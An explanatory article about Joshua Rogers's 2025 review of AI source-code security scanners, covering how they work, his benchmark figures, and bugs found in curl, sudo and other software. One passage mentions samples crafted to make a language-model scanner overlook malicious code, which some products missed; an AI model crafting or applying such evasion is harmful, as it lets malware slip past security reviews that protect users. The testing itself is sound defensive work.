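# Joshua Rogers's 2025 review of AI source-code security scanners

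## Who wrote the review, and how AI code scanners work

In September 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers published *Hacking with AI SASTs*, a review of commercial products that use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to look for security flaws in source code. SAST stands for static application security testing, which means searching a program's code for flaws without running it. Rogers tried five of these scanners on samples with known flaws and on well-known open-source programs. He was convinced that they work, ranked ZeroPath first, and expected such tools to take over much of the code review that people now do. The post was widely shared, partly because one of the programs was curl, a data-transfer tool whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was well known for complaining about worthless AI-generated bug reports.

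Rogers dates the review 18 September 2025 in an index of his posts, *LLM Feed for Hacker Joshua Rogers' blog* (2026). That was during KazHackStan, a security conference held in Almaty from 17 to 19 September, according to ISSAI (2025), a Kazakh AI institute that took part. Rogers spoke there from slides also titled *Hacking with AI SASTs*, which he had put together less than a day beforehand. He published a follow-up, *Retrospective*, on 19 October. By then, the curl project had fixed around 150 of the bugs.

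Rogers comes from Melbourne and lives in Poland. His *About Me* page, which he calls outdated, lists a degree in applied mathematics and a job on the security team of the browser maker Opera Software from late 2020 to early 2024. In January 2025 he began working full-time for a cryptocurrency firm. He already knew how to find flaws without an AI product. In 2023 he published 55 vulnerabilities in Squid, a web proxy that he later examined again with the scanners. He was also not a general enthusiast for language models. Six months before the review he posted an essay titled *LLMs are destroying art*, and in late 2025 he wrote several posts about bad AI-generated code. That makes his praise for the scanners more credible, though a buyer with less experience might get less out of them.

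### Spell-checkers and grammar checkers

A conventional static analyzer works from rules. Suppose a web page pastes a name from a form into a database query. An attacker can type a fragment of the query language instead of a name and change what the database does, a flaw known as SQL injection. To catch it, the analyzer uses taint analysis, which follows untrusted data from its source (the form) to a sink where it could do harm (the query) and issues a warning unless some step on the way makes the data safe. Someone must specify in advance which functions count as sources, sinks and safe steps. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used analyzers, work from queries and rules of this kind.

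Such a tool can make two kinds of error: a false positive, which is an alarm about a flaw that isn't real, and a false negative, which is a real flaw it doesn't report. Engineers at Datadog, a monitoring company that sells a static analyzer, describe these tools as risk-averse by design, flagging whatever looks dangerous and leaving people to triage the results by sorting out which are real and worth fixing. In Corgea's *Whitepaper* (2024), Ahmad Sadeddin, founder of the AI scanner company, cites one study in which commercial analyzers missed between 56% and 68% of flaws, and another in which only 18% to 36% of their alarms were correct. He was selling an alternative to those analyzers, so he had reason to pick unflattering studies.

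In *Retrospective*, Rogers compares a traditional analyzer to a spell-checker, which holds a list of known mistakes, and an AI scanner to a grammar checker, which uses the surrounding text to decide whether something is a mistake. For example, a comment might promise a positive integer while the check below it lets zero through. Neither line is a known mistake by itself. The error is that they disagree, and a tool has to make some sense of the comment to notice it. Rogers saw the irony that language models are also pattern matchers, but in his view they differ because their patterns come from more or less the whole internet.

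### How he came to the five products

The review was not planned as a study but came out of Rogers's search for a tool his company could purchase. He told Josh Bressers, host of the *Open Source Security* podcast, that the company reviewed code itself and wanted an AI tool to take on some of that work. It started with Almanax, which worked well for finding malicious code in JavaScript packages. Rogers then looked for other tools, found a second product that did better, and came across ZeroPath more or less by chance. He and a colleague deliberately set a low bar and did not require a tool to do everything, as long as it did something.

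Rogers searched Google for phrases such as "LLM vulnerability scanner" and found established vendors that, in his view, had merely added AI to old products, along with hobby projects, blog posts and academic papers. His useful leads came from Reddit discussions and a friend who searched Crunchbase, a database of startups. He tested Almanax, Amplify Security, Corgea, Gecko Security and ZeroPath, all on free trials. He left out DryRun Security because its trial required a contract with a free first month, and he could not be bothered with it. DryRun's founder gave him access afterwards, but at that point the product could scan only pull requests, which are changes submitted for review before being merged into a project, so he could not run it on all of curl as he had with ZeroPath.

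Rogers disclosed that nobody had paid him and that the vendors did not know he would write about them. In the same paragraph, he said he would gladly take money or shares from any of these companies to find flaws in open-source software with their product and advertise that he had done so. The prospect of such work gave him some reason to review the companies kindly, although he wrote that Gecko and Amplify hardly worked. His offer is a good reason to give more weight to findings that outsiders could check than to his general impressions.

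### From upload to report

Rogers describes the scanners as working in three stages, but warns that he does not know how any of them work inside. The slide on this is titled "How They Work.. Maybe." He based his account on what the tools printed during scans and on a technical post by ZeroPath, and assumed that the other vendors do something similar. Some of it can be checked against what the vendors have published.

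In the first stage, intake, the user uploads the code or connects a repository on a service such as GitHub, and the product "indexes" it. Rogers guessed that indexing involved an abstract syntax tree and retrieval-augmented generation. An abstract syntax tree is a diagram of the code's grammar in which each function, assignment and call is a node. In retrieval-augmented generation, the product cuts the code into pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers so that similar pieces get similar numbers, and later fetches the relevant pieces for the model to read.

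Two vendors' descriptions support his first guess. In *How ZeroPath Works*, ZeroPath's co-founder Raphael Karger (2024) describes building a syntax tree and deriving from it a call graph, a map of which functions call which. ZeroPath then marks on the map the points that outsiders can reach over the web and the login checks that guard them. On their Y Combinator launch page, Gecko's founders also describe a custom code index as the base of their design. Rogers's guess about retrieval probably doesn't apply to all these products. He saw the technique in metis, an open-source scanner from the chip designer Arm, whose code he could read. But Sadeddin criticises it in Corgea's white paper for drawing in irrelevant files, and presents his own engine as the solution.

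During intake, some products also try to establish what the program is for, to avoid false alarms. When Rogers scanned Squid, for example, a scanner warned that users could make the server fetch outside addresses. That would be a flaw in most web applications (server-side request forgery), but Squid is a proxy, so it is meant to fetch outside addresses.

Scanners also exclude some code at intake. Almanax silently skipped any directory named "tests". Corgea scanned only what it identified as the main application in a repository, and the company told Rogers that it skips files that look deliberately vulnerable. He thought an attacker could easily abuse this by making malicious code look like a test.

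The second stage is the search for candidate flaws. A model can't simply be given several hundred thousand lines of code and asked to find the vulnerabilities, so it needs starting points. Rogers reports that some products find these by running older tools, such as CodeQL or opengrep (an open-source offshoot of Semgrep), with very permissive rules that raise many false alarms but miss few real flaws. Others search the syntax tree for risky sources and sinks. Judging by its output, ZeroPath also asks the model to look for vulnerabilities in each function and each file. From each starting point, the scanner looks up the definitions of other functions, follows variables and checks whether untrusted data can reach that point.

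In an example by the security blogger noperator, a permissive CodeQL query for use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed, returned more than 1,700 candidates. The blogger then used a parser to fetch the code around each one so that a language model could judge it in context.

In the third stage, the product tries to remove false positives, merges duplicates and gives each remaining finding a severity rating. Karger describes separate AI agents for different classes of flaw. Each agent looks for defences that would block the attack and requests more evidence when its confidence is low. A finding is kept only if the attack seems practical enough. Rogers found this stage inconsistent across the products. The severity ratings were especially erratic, with trivial issues rated critical and serious ones rated low.

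Filtering can also fail less visibly, by discarding a real flaw for a plausible reason. Corgea's white paper contains what looks like an example, which Sadeddin presented as a success. A conventional scanner had flagged a web page for switching off its protection against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a hostile site makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site. Corgea dismissed the alarm, partly because the page requires a login. But the attack exploits a login the victim already has, so requiring one is no defence.

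### Does the model find the bugs, or only filter them?

In early October 2025, alganet, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, argued that older analyzers supply all the candidate bugs that AI scanners examine, which would mean the scanners can never find more than those analyzers do. As evidence, alganet cited a sentence in Corgea's white paper about using AI to "filter out irrelevant findings" and ZeroPath's talk of "AI-Enabled Triage". On this reading, AI had not found the curl bugs, and anyone could get much the same result for free by turning an open-source analyzer up to its noisiest setting and asking an ordinary model to sort the output.

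Both companies answered in the thread. Sadeddin, Corgea's chief executive, wrote that its language model both finds and triages issues, and that most of its scanning involves no traditional static analysis. Etienne, a co-founder of ZeroPath, wrote that the company does not use traditional analyzers and built its engine around language models from the start.

The documents mostly support the replies, though less clearly than the replies suggest. The sentence that alganet quoted comes from a passage on reducing false positives; elsewhere in the white paper, Sadeddin describes the model as detecting flaws by reasoning about what code is meant to do. His "most" still allows for some conventional scanning. In the version of its technical post dated 21 September 2024, ZeroPath (2024) listed among its methods "a large set of static rules" describing vulnerable code, which it used to search a codebase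 by meaning. In the revised version, Karger drops that line and says that the product works without rules and uses AI to identify the sources and sinks. That version also carries a notice that the architecture has since changed. Etienne's reply can be true of both versions, because a library of rules for searching by meaning differs from a traditional analyzer. But the company once depended on hand-written patterns more than its later description suggests.

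The bugs themselves are better evidence. Stenberg noted that curl already ran CodeQL, Coverity and several other analyzers and fixed every warning they gave, yet ZeroPath still found about two hundred new potential problems. A defender of alganet's view could argue that the same analyzers might have flagged these too on permissive settings, which may be true of a memory leak. It is hard to believe that they would have flagged code that contradicts its own comment or violates the written standard for an internet protocol, because general-purpose rules don't cover what a particular comment says. The model must therefore have done more than sort warnings for at least some of ZeroPath's findings.

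Thomas Ptacek, who co-founded the security company Matasano, thought the distinction didn't matter. He guessed that the models mostly run existing analysis tools and generate and reject large numbers of hypotheses, and he saw no reason for a person hunting for flaws to care, since nothing did that job a year earlier. alganet replied that in that case the vendors should stop advertising AI. Ptacek is right about buyers, but the distinction matters more to someone who wants to build a free equivalent or know which kinds of flaw a product will always miss. There is some evidence for the hybrid design. *Needles and haystacks*, published in 2026 by Semgrep, which sells conventional analysis tools, found that a model given the same prompt did consistently better when conventional filtering first picked out the interesting spots than when it got whole files.

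### Scanning twice, then asking for everything

Language models give varying answers to the same question, so two AI scans of identical code produce different lists of findings. Rogers considers this an advantage and built his routine on it. He runs a full scan, which covers the whole codebase, and then repeats it unchanged. Next he adds a policy, a plain-language instruction about what to look for, and scans a third time. When he doesn't understand a finding, he gives it to ChatGPT with the relevant code and asks whether the bug is real. The runbook on his slides instead ends with an automatic scan of a pull request.

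The policy that worked best for Rogers covers security vulnerabilities of every kind, as well as non-security bugs likely to crash the program, break it badly or make it seriously unstable. Its last instruction is to "try to understand the intent that the programmer had" and report any place where the code does something else. ZeroPath marks which findings come from a policy, and Rogers writes that many of the critical findings came from this one. ZeroPath appears to apply a policy to every function in turn, judging by its debug output.

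Corgea has a button that rewrites a user's policy in more detail, and Rogers published the rewritten version of his own. It is several times longer but narrower in what it counts as a finding. A mismatch between intent and code now counts only if it could lead to a vulnerability or a critical malfunction, and a true finding must fit an entry in CWE, the public catalogue of software weakness types. Those conditions could screen out some of the oddities that Rogers valued most, though he did not measure the difference between the two versions.

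Repeating a scan increases the chance of finding a given bug. For example, suppose each scan independently has a 0.6 probability of catching a bug. Two scans both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one catches it with probability 0.84. A third scan raises that to about 0.94. If each scan has only a 0.1 probability of catching the bug, the probability after two scans is still only 0.19.

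Real scans are not fully independent, because they share a model and an index. If the product skips a file at intake, repeating the scan will not find the flaw in it. Rogers's third scan also changes the instructions, so it can find bugs that the instructions for the first two did not cover. He did not report how many new findings each scan added, so the size of the gain is unknown. Variation between scans also complicates comparisons between products, because a tool that misses a flaw in one scan might have caught it in the next.

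Repeating a scan also produces more false alarms, which a person has to read. A false alarm that has a 0.3 chance of appearing in any one scan has a 0.51 chance of appearing in at least one of two. Rogers accepted this because a missed flaw bothered him more than a false alarm.

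## Tests on code with known flaws

Before turning to real software, Rogers ran the products on code whose flaws he already knew. He describes a standardised set of samples covering 14 types of weakness from the CWE catalogue, including SQL injection, path traversal and prototype pollution. In path traversal, a program builds a file name from user input without checking it, so a visitor can leave the intended folder and read private files elsewhere on the server. Prototype pollution is typical of JavaScript, where objects inherit default properties from a shared template. An attacker who can write to the template can change how objects behave throughout the program.

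Most of the 14 types of flaw concern web applications. The list includes no buffer overflows or other memory errors. Such errors are common in C, the language of curl and sudo, which Rogers scanned later. The list also omits mismatches between what a programmer intended and what the code does, the findings he came to value most. A high score on these samples is therefore weak evidence of how well a scanner will do on a program like curl.

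Rogers also scanned a collection of malicious JavaScript packages. Malicious code works as its author intended, so the scanner has to detect a hostile purpose rather than a mistake. He had started to add a second collection, from Datadog, when his employer's security team asked why he had unzipped known malware on his computer. He also tried a few samples designed to make a language model overlook malicious code. Almanax missed them, and Corgea caught them only some of the time.

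| Product | Vulnerable samples found | Malicious packages found |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath | practically 100% | not deliberately tested |
| Almanax | 85% | about 15% |
| Corgea | 80% | about 30% |
| Gecko | almost none | none |
| Amplify | almost none | none |

Almanax missed flaws including a basic SQL injection in a ten-line program, and it had trouble with flaws that spanned several files. Corgea found some flaws in the samples that Rogers had not noticed, but the quality of its results depended heavily on the programming language. Rogers left ZeroPath out of the malware test because the company did not advertise malware detection, though the scanner still flagged some malicious code.

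In a separate test, ZeroPath caught what Rogers calls a "very obvious" SQL injection in a pull request, and Corgea missed it. Rogers is harsher in his slides, where he writes that Corgea's pull-request reviews "failed hard", but he gives no other example. Since results vary between runs, a single miss can't show how often Corgea would miss such a flaw. The miss is still serious, because conventional tools routinely look for SQL injection.

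### Where the figures and the verdicts disagree

Almanax found slightly more of the vulnerable samples than Corgea did, yet Rogers calls Corgea "a big step up" and ranks it second, ahead of Almanax, for success at finding vulnerabilities. He may have ranked it higher because he gave more weight to results on real software. In large codebases Almanax found "very few" issues, which he did not count, whereas Corgea found some major issues in Squid that involved multiple files. In his slides, Rogers also credits Corgea with "nearly all" of the test cases, which somewhat overstates its 80%.

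The malware results are harder to reconcile with Rogers's conclusions. Corgea's score is twice Almanax's, but in the review he recommends Almanax for catching malicious code and faults Corgea at the same task. According to the slides, malicious-code detection "didn't work at all (except Almanax)", and Rogers told Bressers that Almanax worked "really well" on such packages. By his figures, however, Almanax missed 85% of the malicious packages. Either a figure or the praise is wrong, or the praise refers to packages other than the ones he scored.

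Rogers has not cleared this up. He does not mention the percentages in his October follow-up, and they were unchanged in the review as of January 2026. Anyone choosing a scanner to catch malicious packages would have to run the test again.

### What the percentages leave out

Rogers does not give the number of samples. If there were 20, Almanax found only one more than Corgea, 17 versus 16. Even with 100 samples, each score would have a standard error of about four points, so their five-point gap could easily be due to chance. Only the large differences, such as the one between ZeroPath and Gecko, are reliable.

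He does not explain his scoring either. A detection could mean that the scanner named the right flaw on the right line, or only that it flagged something in the right file. He mentions no harmless samples, and without them a scanner that flagged every file would score 100%. *RealVuln* (2026), a later comparison of 15 scanners, has a fuller design. Its test set has 26 deliberately vulnerable Python projects with 796 hand-labelled findings, plus 120 traps to catch false alarms.

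Corgea skips code that looks deliberately vulnerable, as test samples do, so some of its misses may have been in files it never examined. Almanax also excludes some files, which could have lowered its score, depending on how Rogers arranged the samples.

He also reports no score for a conventional scanner on the same samples, so the percentages can't show that AI added anything. *Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark* (Konstantinov and Iarlykanova, 2025), a set of slides for the Black Hat Europe security conference, gives conventional tools detection rates of 80% to 100% on the OWASP Benchmark, a standard set of vulnerable test programs, but zero on its own 33 examples of realistic logic flaws. In one example, an online shop checks a customer's coupons and removes duplicates, but then applies the discounts from the original list, so a customer who enters the same coupon twice gets the discount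 twice. The comparison is rough because the samples differ from Rogers's, but 80% or 85% on standard flaws is no better than what older tools achieve.

A language model may also have seen public samples in training, perhaps alongside an explanation of the flaw. It could then recognise a sample without being able to find a similar flaw in unfamiliar code. Rogers saw a related problem with old bugs in real software, because a scanner might look up the public CVE and report it. He concluded that false negatives are difficult to test for, but his slides list a "low false negative rate" among his findings.

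### The loop that every scanner missed

An unpublished bug is a better test of what a scanner misses, because the answer isn't already in the model or in a database of known flaws. The closest example in the review is a bug Rogers had found by hand in image-size, a JavaScript package that reads image dimensions and had 14.5 million weekly downloads at the time.

Some image formats store their contents in a series of boxes, each of which declares its own size. To get from one box to the next, the package adds the size of the current box to its position in the file. Suppose a 200-byte file contains a box at position 40 with a declared size of zero:

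1. The package finds the box at position 40.
2. It calculates where to continue: 40 + 0 = 40.
3. Position 40 is still before the end of the file, so it searches again from there and finds the same box.

The package repeats these steps forever. On a server that accepts images from users, one such file is enough to hang the application.

None of the scanners reported the infinite loop in image-size. Rogers then wrote a policy that described infinite loops in detail, and that failed too, though he does not say which products he tried it on. The policy's wording may have been part of the problem. Both of its examples were loops that never assign a value to the variable controlling them, whereas the loop in image-size assigns its position on every pass, but to the same value as before. The policy also told the scanner to report a loop only if it could identify an input that would make it run forever.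 A differently worded policy might have worked, but it would be much easier to write for someone who already knew the bug.

Rogers had reported the bug to the project in April 2025 and submitted a fix, and the official vulnerability record, VulnCheck's *image-size 2.0.2 Denial of Service* (2026), gives 18 April 2025 as the date it became public. GitLab's *GHSA-m5qc-5hw7-8vg7* (2025) describes an earlier infinite loop in the same package, also caused by a box of size zero and disclosed on 2 April 2025. The security company Snyk classifies Rogers's bug as a way around the fix for that one. If any of this information had reached the models, it should have made the bug easier to find, so it does not excuse their failure to find it.

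Snyk's *Infinite loop Affecting image-size package, versions* (2026) still listed no fixed version in June 2026. Version 2.0.3 of the package came out on 14 September 2026, about 17 months after Rogers's report. DevGuard's *GHSA-5p2g-fcmc-qvqq* (2026) lists only earlier versions as affected, and Snyk's *image-size* page shows no known vulnerabilities in 2.0.3 or later releases.

One bug isn't enough to estimate a miss rate, especially since Rogers chose it because the scanners had missed it. On the podcast, he described another miss, in a program by a friend of a friend, written in a very hard-to-read style of C that predates the 1999 standard. He and a friend could see vulnerabilities in it when they looked closely, but the scan found none. Rogers excused this because he thought a human reviewer would have given up straight away, but an empty report would still have given the program's owner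 false reassurance.

### Tests from 2026

Eddie Zhang tried several AI approaches on an unpublished bug in phpIPAM, a web application for managing network addresses. The bug let a logged-in user make the server load a file that it shouldn't. Its official record, PRJBLK's *PHPIPAM Authenticated LFI* (2026), dates from 4 July 2026, after the test. According to a summary by the training company PentesterLab (2026), Semgrep missed the bug, and so did Strix, an autonomous AI agent, after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Leading commercial models found it only on some attempts.

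A model running on local hardware found the flaw every time. A simple program made it go through the code file by file, using 120 million tokens, so it was not necessarily a more capable model. Almost every model spotted the flaw once it reached the right file, so the commercial models missed it mostly because they had not read that file. A buyer can improve coverage by paying for more reading. Poor coverage is a less likely explanation for the missed image-size flaw, because ZeroPath appears to examine each function in turn and still reported nothing.

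ZeroPath later published a much larger test, of Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 rather than its own scanner. In *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, Walker (2026) gave the model 435 C functions with known vulnerabilities from real projects, along with the repaired version of each. Walker tried four sets of instructions, three times each. In a typical run, the model identified between 25.1% and 28.5% of the known flaws, depending on the instructions. It also reported problems in 37% to 52% of the repaired functions. Some of those problems may have been real, since a repaired function can contain other bugs, but Walker thought it implausible that all of them were.

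These rates are far below the 80% to 100% that Rogers reported for the top three products. Walker tested a bare model on real C functions without their surrounding code, while Rogers tested finished products on standard samples. ZeroPath sells the kind of elaborate system that Walker recommends building around a model, so a poor result for the bare model is in the company's interest. But Walker explained the scoring and published the code and data, so others can check the result.

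Walker's figures also bear on Rogers's practice of scanning the same code repeatedly. With the most successful instructions, which included a second AI agent to check the findings, a single run caught about 28.5% of the flaws, and three runs together caught 36.8%. If every flaw had the same 0.285 chance of detection in each independent run, three runs would have caught about 63% (1 − 0.715³). Repetition helped, but the model was likely to miss a flaw again after missing it once.

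Academic researchers have found similarly mixed results. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested a language-model approach and the free edition of Semgrep on four add-ons for WordPress, the website software, each with a known flaw. The language-model approach identified three of the four flaws, with detection rates of up to 63%, while Semgrep identified none. Semgrep reported other issues in three of the add-ons, and the researchers note that better rules might have improved its result. Four flaws are too few to estimate reliably how often either method would succeed on other code.

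*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compared five specialised AI detectors, two general-purpose agents and four traditional tools on 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java. It then examined 24 active open-source projects that had no list of right answers to check against. The researchers checked a sample of 6,442 warnings from these projects and classified the causes of 5,896 false positives, which suggests that roughly nine in ten of the warnings were wrong. Both the AI detectors and the traditional tools had very high rates of false alarms.

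## Bugs found in curl, sudo and other real software

Rogers also scanned about 20 well-known open-source programs, for which he had no list of answers to check against. He reports hundreds of real bugs, including more than 200 that ZeroPath found in Squid. The other programs included sudo, which lets permitted users run commands as an administrator, and Next.js, a framework for building websites.

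Rogers doesn't say how many of the Squid bugs its developers confirmed, so that total depends on his own judgement. He knows Squid well, but the evidence from curl is much stronger because curl's maintainers checked the reports and published their fixes. He estimates that ZeroPath found about 98% of the bugs curl fixed, so the curl results are hardly evidence about the other products.

### Comments that contradict the code

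Rogers thought the scanners were most valuable for finding inconsistencies, such as code that doesn't do what its comments or documentation describe. In curl, a comment described one argument of the function Curl_resolv as optional, but the function wrote to it every time. A programmer who believed the comment and left the argument out could crash the program. The maintainers fixed this by correcting the comment. Stenberg mentions in *A new breed of analyzers* that an outdated comment can also lead a tool that checks code against comments to report a bug in code that is fine.

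Another example comes from SASL, a framework through which a program and a server agree on a login method. curl stores the methods a server offers as a row of bits, with a 1 for each method on offer. If a login attempt breaks down partway, curl should take that method off the list and try another. The comment in the code described exactly that, but the line below it used an operation called XOR, which flips a bit instead of clearing it. Suppose there are four methods and the list is 0110:

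- If the failed method is on the list, 0110 XOR 0010 gives 0100. The method is gone, as intended.
- If the failed method is not on the list, 0110 XOR 1000 gives 1110. curl has added a method that the server never offered.

The new line in curl's source code clears the bit whatever its value, so the first case still gives 0100 and the second leaves the list at 0110. Stenberg (2025), in *[RELEASE] curl 8.17.0*, describes the change as "clear canceled mechanism instead of toggling it".

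ZeroPath (2025) wrote that the old line "does the opposite" of removing the method. That is true only if the method's bit is already 0, which probably never happened in practice. curl chooses a method only from those on the list, so the bit is normally 1 when curl reaches this line, and XOR removes the method correctly. Rogers describes the bug as a failure to disable methods that the server offered but curl did not support. However, an offered method also has its bit set to 1, so XOR would remove it too. The scanner found a real mistake, but it was most likely harmless unless someone later changed the surrounding code.

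ZeroPath's post came out two days after Rogers's *Retrospective* and gives the same examples, often in the same words, so it doesn't count as a second source for such finds. Stenberg's post and curl's release notes are better confirmation.

### Breaches of internet standards

The scanner also reported places where curl violated a protocol's standard. When curl sends mail over SMTP, it can start with an unencrypted connection and ask the server what it supports. A server that supports encryption includes the keyword STARTTLS in its answer, and curl can then switch to an encrypted connection. The standard makes these keywords case-insensitive, but curl recognised only upper case. If a server answered "starttls", curl treated the server as not supporting encryption and could send the mail unencrypted. curl had the same bug in its handling of IMAP, a protocol for reading mail. Version 8.17.0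 fixed both, along with the same bug in POP3, a third mail protocol.

TFTP is a simple file-transfer protocol. A TFTP client should note the address and port from which the server first replies and ignore packets from anywhere else. curl instead treated the sender of each new packet as the server. An attacker on the same network could therefore send the next piece of a file, and curl would accept it and continue the transfer with the attacker. curl now keeps the first address for the whole transfer.

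Rogers considered these violations of protocol standards the coolest finds, because no human doing a general review would read the standard for every protocol curl supports.

The scanners also found ordinary coding mistakes in curl. Its code for HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, mixed up milliseconds and nanoseconds when checking whether a connection had timed out. When a user resumed an interrupted upload over SFTP, a protocol for secure file transfer, curl could leave an incomplete file on the server without reporting an error.

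### Memory leaks and dead code

Rogers reports memory leaks in nearly every part of curl. A leak occurs when a program reserves memory and never releases it. One function in curl's code for Kerberos, a login system common on company networks, stored a message from the server and checked that it was four bytes long. If it wasn't, the function exited without releasing the memory. A hostile server could trigger this repeatedly and make curl use more and more memory.

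Stenberg writes that this leak had been in plain sight for over a decade. curl's tests check for leaks, but a test can detect one only if it runs the exact code path where the leak occurs.

Rogers's first report to curl, in mid-September 2025, concerned Kerberos logins for FTP, an old file-transfer protocol. ZeroPath had found that the code could read past the end of a block of memory. It had also found an endless loop in the normal login process, which had kept the feature from working since 2024. Nobody could reach the vulnerable code, so curl did not issue a CVE, and Stenberg put that down to "sheer luck". The maintainers then removed the whole feature.

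Rogers considered this a good result, because unmaintained code is a risk in itself and proof that it is broken gives a project a reason to delete it. In sudo, ZeroPath found a memory error that could never occur because audit logging was completely broken. The broken logging was arguably the more important discovery, since administrators use the logs to see who did what.

### How curl's maintainers sorted the reports

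After the Kerberos report, Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 suspected issues. Stenberg and another curl developer, Stefan Eissing, worked through it in a couple of days and merged about 50 fixes. They thought they had finished, but Rogers immediately sent a second list of 47 issues and then a third of 158, bringing the total to more than 400.

By 19 October, Rogers had counted around 150 fixes and expected about 200 by the end of the following week. On 21 October, ZeroPath reported a total of nearly 170. The company attributed 20 proposed changes to Rogers and around 130 patches to the maintainers. Those add up to only about 150, so the higher figure is less certain.

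A report could be accurate without leading to a fix. Rogers writes that Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the reports were false positives. Stenberg's own post gives no such percentage, but he found "remarkably few" complete false positives. Many other reports led to no change because the issues were too minor or the maintainers didn't quite agree with them. If the 20% estimate held for the first list, that list would have contained about 40 false positives, 50 issues worth fixing and 110 reports in between. The maintainers were still working through the later lists when Stenberg wrote.

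Most of the bugs found were small. Stenberg's examples include mixed-up variables, confused return codes and leaks in unusual situations. His announcement of the November release, *curl 8.17.0*, lists 448 bug fixes, only one of them a security fix. If all of the nearly 170 fixes went into that release, they made up about 38% of the total, a large share for one tool. Stenberg still thought people were too impressed by the raw numbers, because curl normally fixes several hundred bugs per release.

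### Why ZeroPath found what other tools had missed

Stenberg thinks a main reason is that ZeroPath reads all the source code without having to compile it into a working program. curl has run on more than 100 operating systems and supports many alternative libraries for tasks such as encryption. Any one compiled version includes only some of this code, and the older analyzers curl uses examine only that code. No project could compile and check every combination, so ZeroPath covered a lot of code that hardly any other analyzer had looked at.

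This explanation gives the language model less of the credit. Some rule-based scanners, including Semgrep, also read source files without a build, so they would have the same advantage in coverage. But they would still need a rule for TFTP addresses to find the TFTP bug.

Stenberg called the new tools "more evolution than revolution". He saw them as the next step after stricter compilers, code analyzers and fuzzing, which feeds a program lots of unusual input to make it fail. He acknowledged that he might be speaking too early.

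A commenter under Rogers's post said that these products had found nothing in newer C programs, but didn't name the programs, so nobody can check the result. The commenter suspected that the products did well on curl because it is large and has old features such as telnet, a protocol for remote logins. Stenberg had suggested almost the reverse, that curl is a good program for such a tool because years of work have already removed the easy bugs. Both could be right, because developers have tested curl's most-used code heavily, but many of the bugs described above were in features that few people use.

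### The sudo bug that Qualys found again

By ZeroPath's count, Rogers's reports led to 36 fixes in sudo in late 2025. In one case, if an administrator set sudo to encrypt its connection to a directory of users but the installed software didn't support encryption, sudo printed a warning and connected without it. At least two of the flaws had not put users at risk because they were in code that had not yet been released.

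One of the 36 came up again in March 2026 in *CrackArmor*, a report by the security company Qualys on AppArmor, the part of some Linux systems that restricts what each program may do. Qualys had found that an ordinary user could change these restrictions, and looked for a way to use this to take over the machine. It found one in sudo, which emails the administrator when something unusual happens. Sudo tried to give up its special powers before starting the mail program, but carried on even if this failed. Qualys used AppArmor to make it fail, so the mail program ran with full powers. On a machine with the Postfix mail server installed, this gave an ordinary user complete control.

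While writing to sudo's maintainer, Qualys discovered that the project had already fixed the flaw in November 2025 and credited ZeroPath with finding it. Qualys had found the same bug independently, which is the best evidence that any of the sudo findings mattered for security. ZeroPath describes the bug as part of a "real attack chain", but researchers carried out the attack as a demonstration. Qualys notes that the sudo flaw would not have been exploitable without the AppArmor flaw.

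The fix took a long time to reach users. On 3 April, almost five months after sudo's developers had changed the code, Bonaccorso (2026) pointed out in *Multiple vulnerabilities in AppArmor* that the sudo flaw now had its own CVE number. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35535* (2026), published the same day, rates the flaw high priority and lists the corrected packages.

### The Mythos scan and the record release

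In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it considered too good at finding security flaws to release to the public yet. Someone with access used it to scan curl, and Stenberg received the report on 6 May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, considered another an ordinary bug, and dismissed the other three as false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes. The report also described about 20 other bugs, with barely any false positives. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was mainly marketing, although he still considered AI tools in general much better at this work than traditional analyzers.

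On 11 May, *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test* (Walker, 2026) compared this single vulnerability with the nearly 170 fixes from Rogers's work. The comparison is unfair to Mythos because ZeroPath scanned curl first, when there were more easy bugs to find. By the time Mythos scanned it, reports from ZeroPath and other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes.

The two numbers also measure different things. ZeroPath's figure includes fixes of every kind, most of them small, whereas the figure for Mythos leaves out the 20 or so ordinary bugs. Rogers also supplied three lists of results, while the Mythos report came from an initial scan. Walker calls the results "comparable" in the text, which is a weaker claim than the title makes. A fair test would run both tools on the same old version of curl.

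Mythos had found few vulnerabilities in curl, but the next release fixed 18, a record for the project. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*, reports that one dated from March 2001, making it the oldest ever reported in curl. According to AISLE (2026), a company that sells a rival AI system, the news about Mythos had prompted a wave of research on curl. AISLE claims credit for six of the 18, including the oldest. Rogers, who had joined the company's research team, reported all six.

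Rogers took part in both rounds, which makes it harder to credit either tool alone. Stenberg had said the earlier results showed what AI could do "when wielded by a competent human", and Rogers was now finding more bugs with a different tool.

The flaw from 2001 was already in the code when ZeroPath, AISLE and Mythos first scanned it, and none of those scans led to a fix. Many of the other flaws were probably there too, since Stenberg puts the median age of curl's vulnerabilities at over six years. The maintainers kept Rogers's 2025 lists private, so outsiders can't rule out that the lists included a few of the later vulnerabilities in some form.

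The next version, *curl 8.22.0*, came out 70 days after the record release and fixed nine more vulnerabilities. Curl's total number of security fixes rose from 170 in version 8.17.0 to 215 in version 8.22.0. The autumn 2025 scans therefore probably missed dozens of vulnerabilities in curl, which is much stronger evidence of false negatives than the single loop in image-size.

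## False alarms, cost, everyday use and Rogers's verdict

False alarms take up a user's time straight away, whereas a missed flaw does no harm until someone exploits it. Rogers estimated that about half of Corgea's findings were wrong, many so plainly that he could dismiss them in moments. Although nearly everything Amplify reported was false, he wrote that Corgea had the most false positives of all, so he must have meant their number rather than their share of each tool's findings.

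ZeroPath produced almost no false alarms in some scans and a great many in others, depending on the code. This was partly because it misread macros in C and C++. A macro is an abbreviation that the compiler expands into longer code. It might contain the length check that makes a line safe, and a scanner that misreads it will report the check as missing. ZeroPath also listed the same issue more than once, both within a scan and across scans, which is a nuisance for anyone who routinely rescans everything. The company told Rogers it would fix this within weeks. Almanax seems to have raised few false alarms about common JavaScript flaws, but it did not find uncommon flaws.

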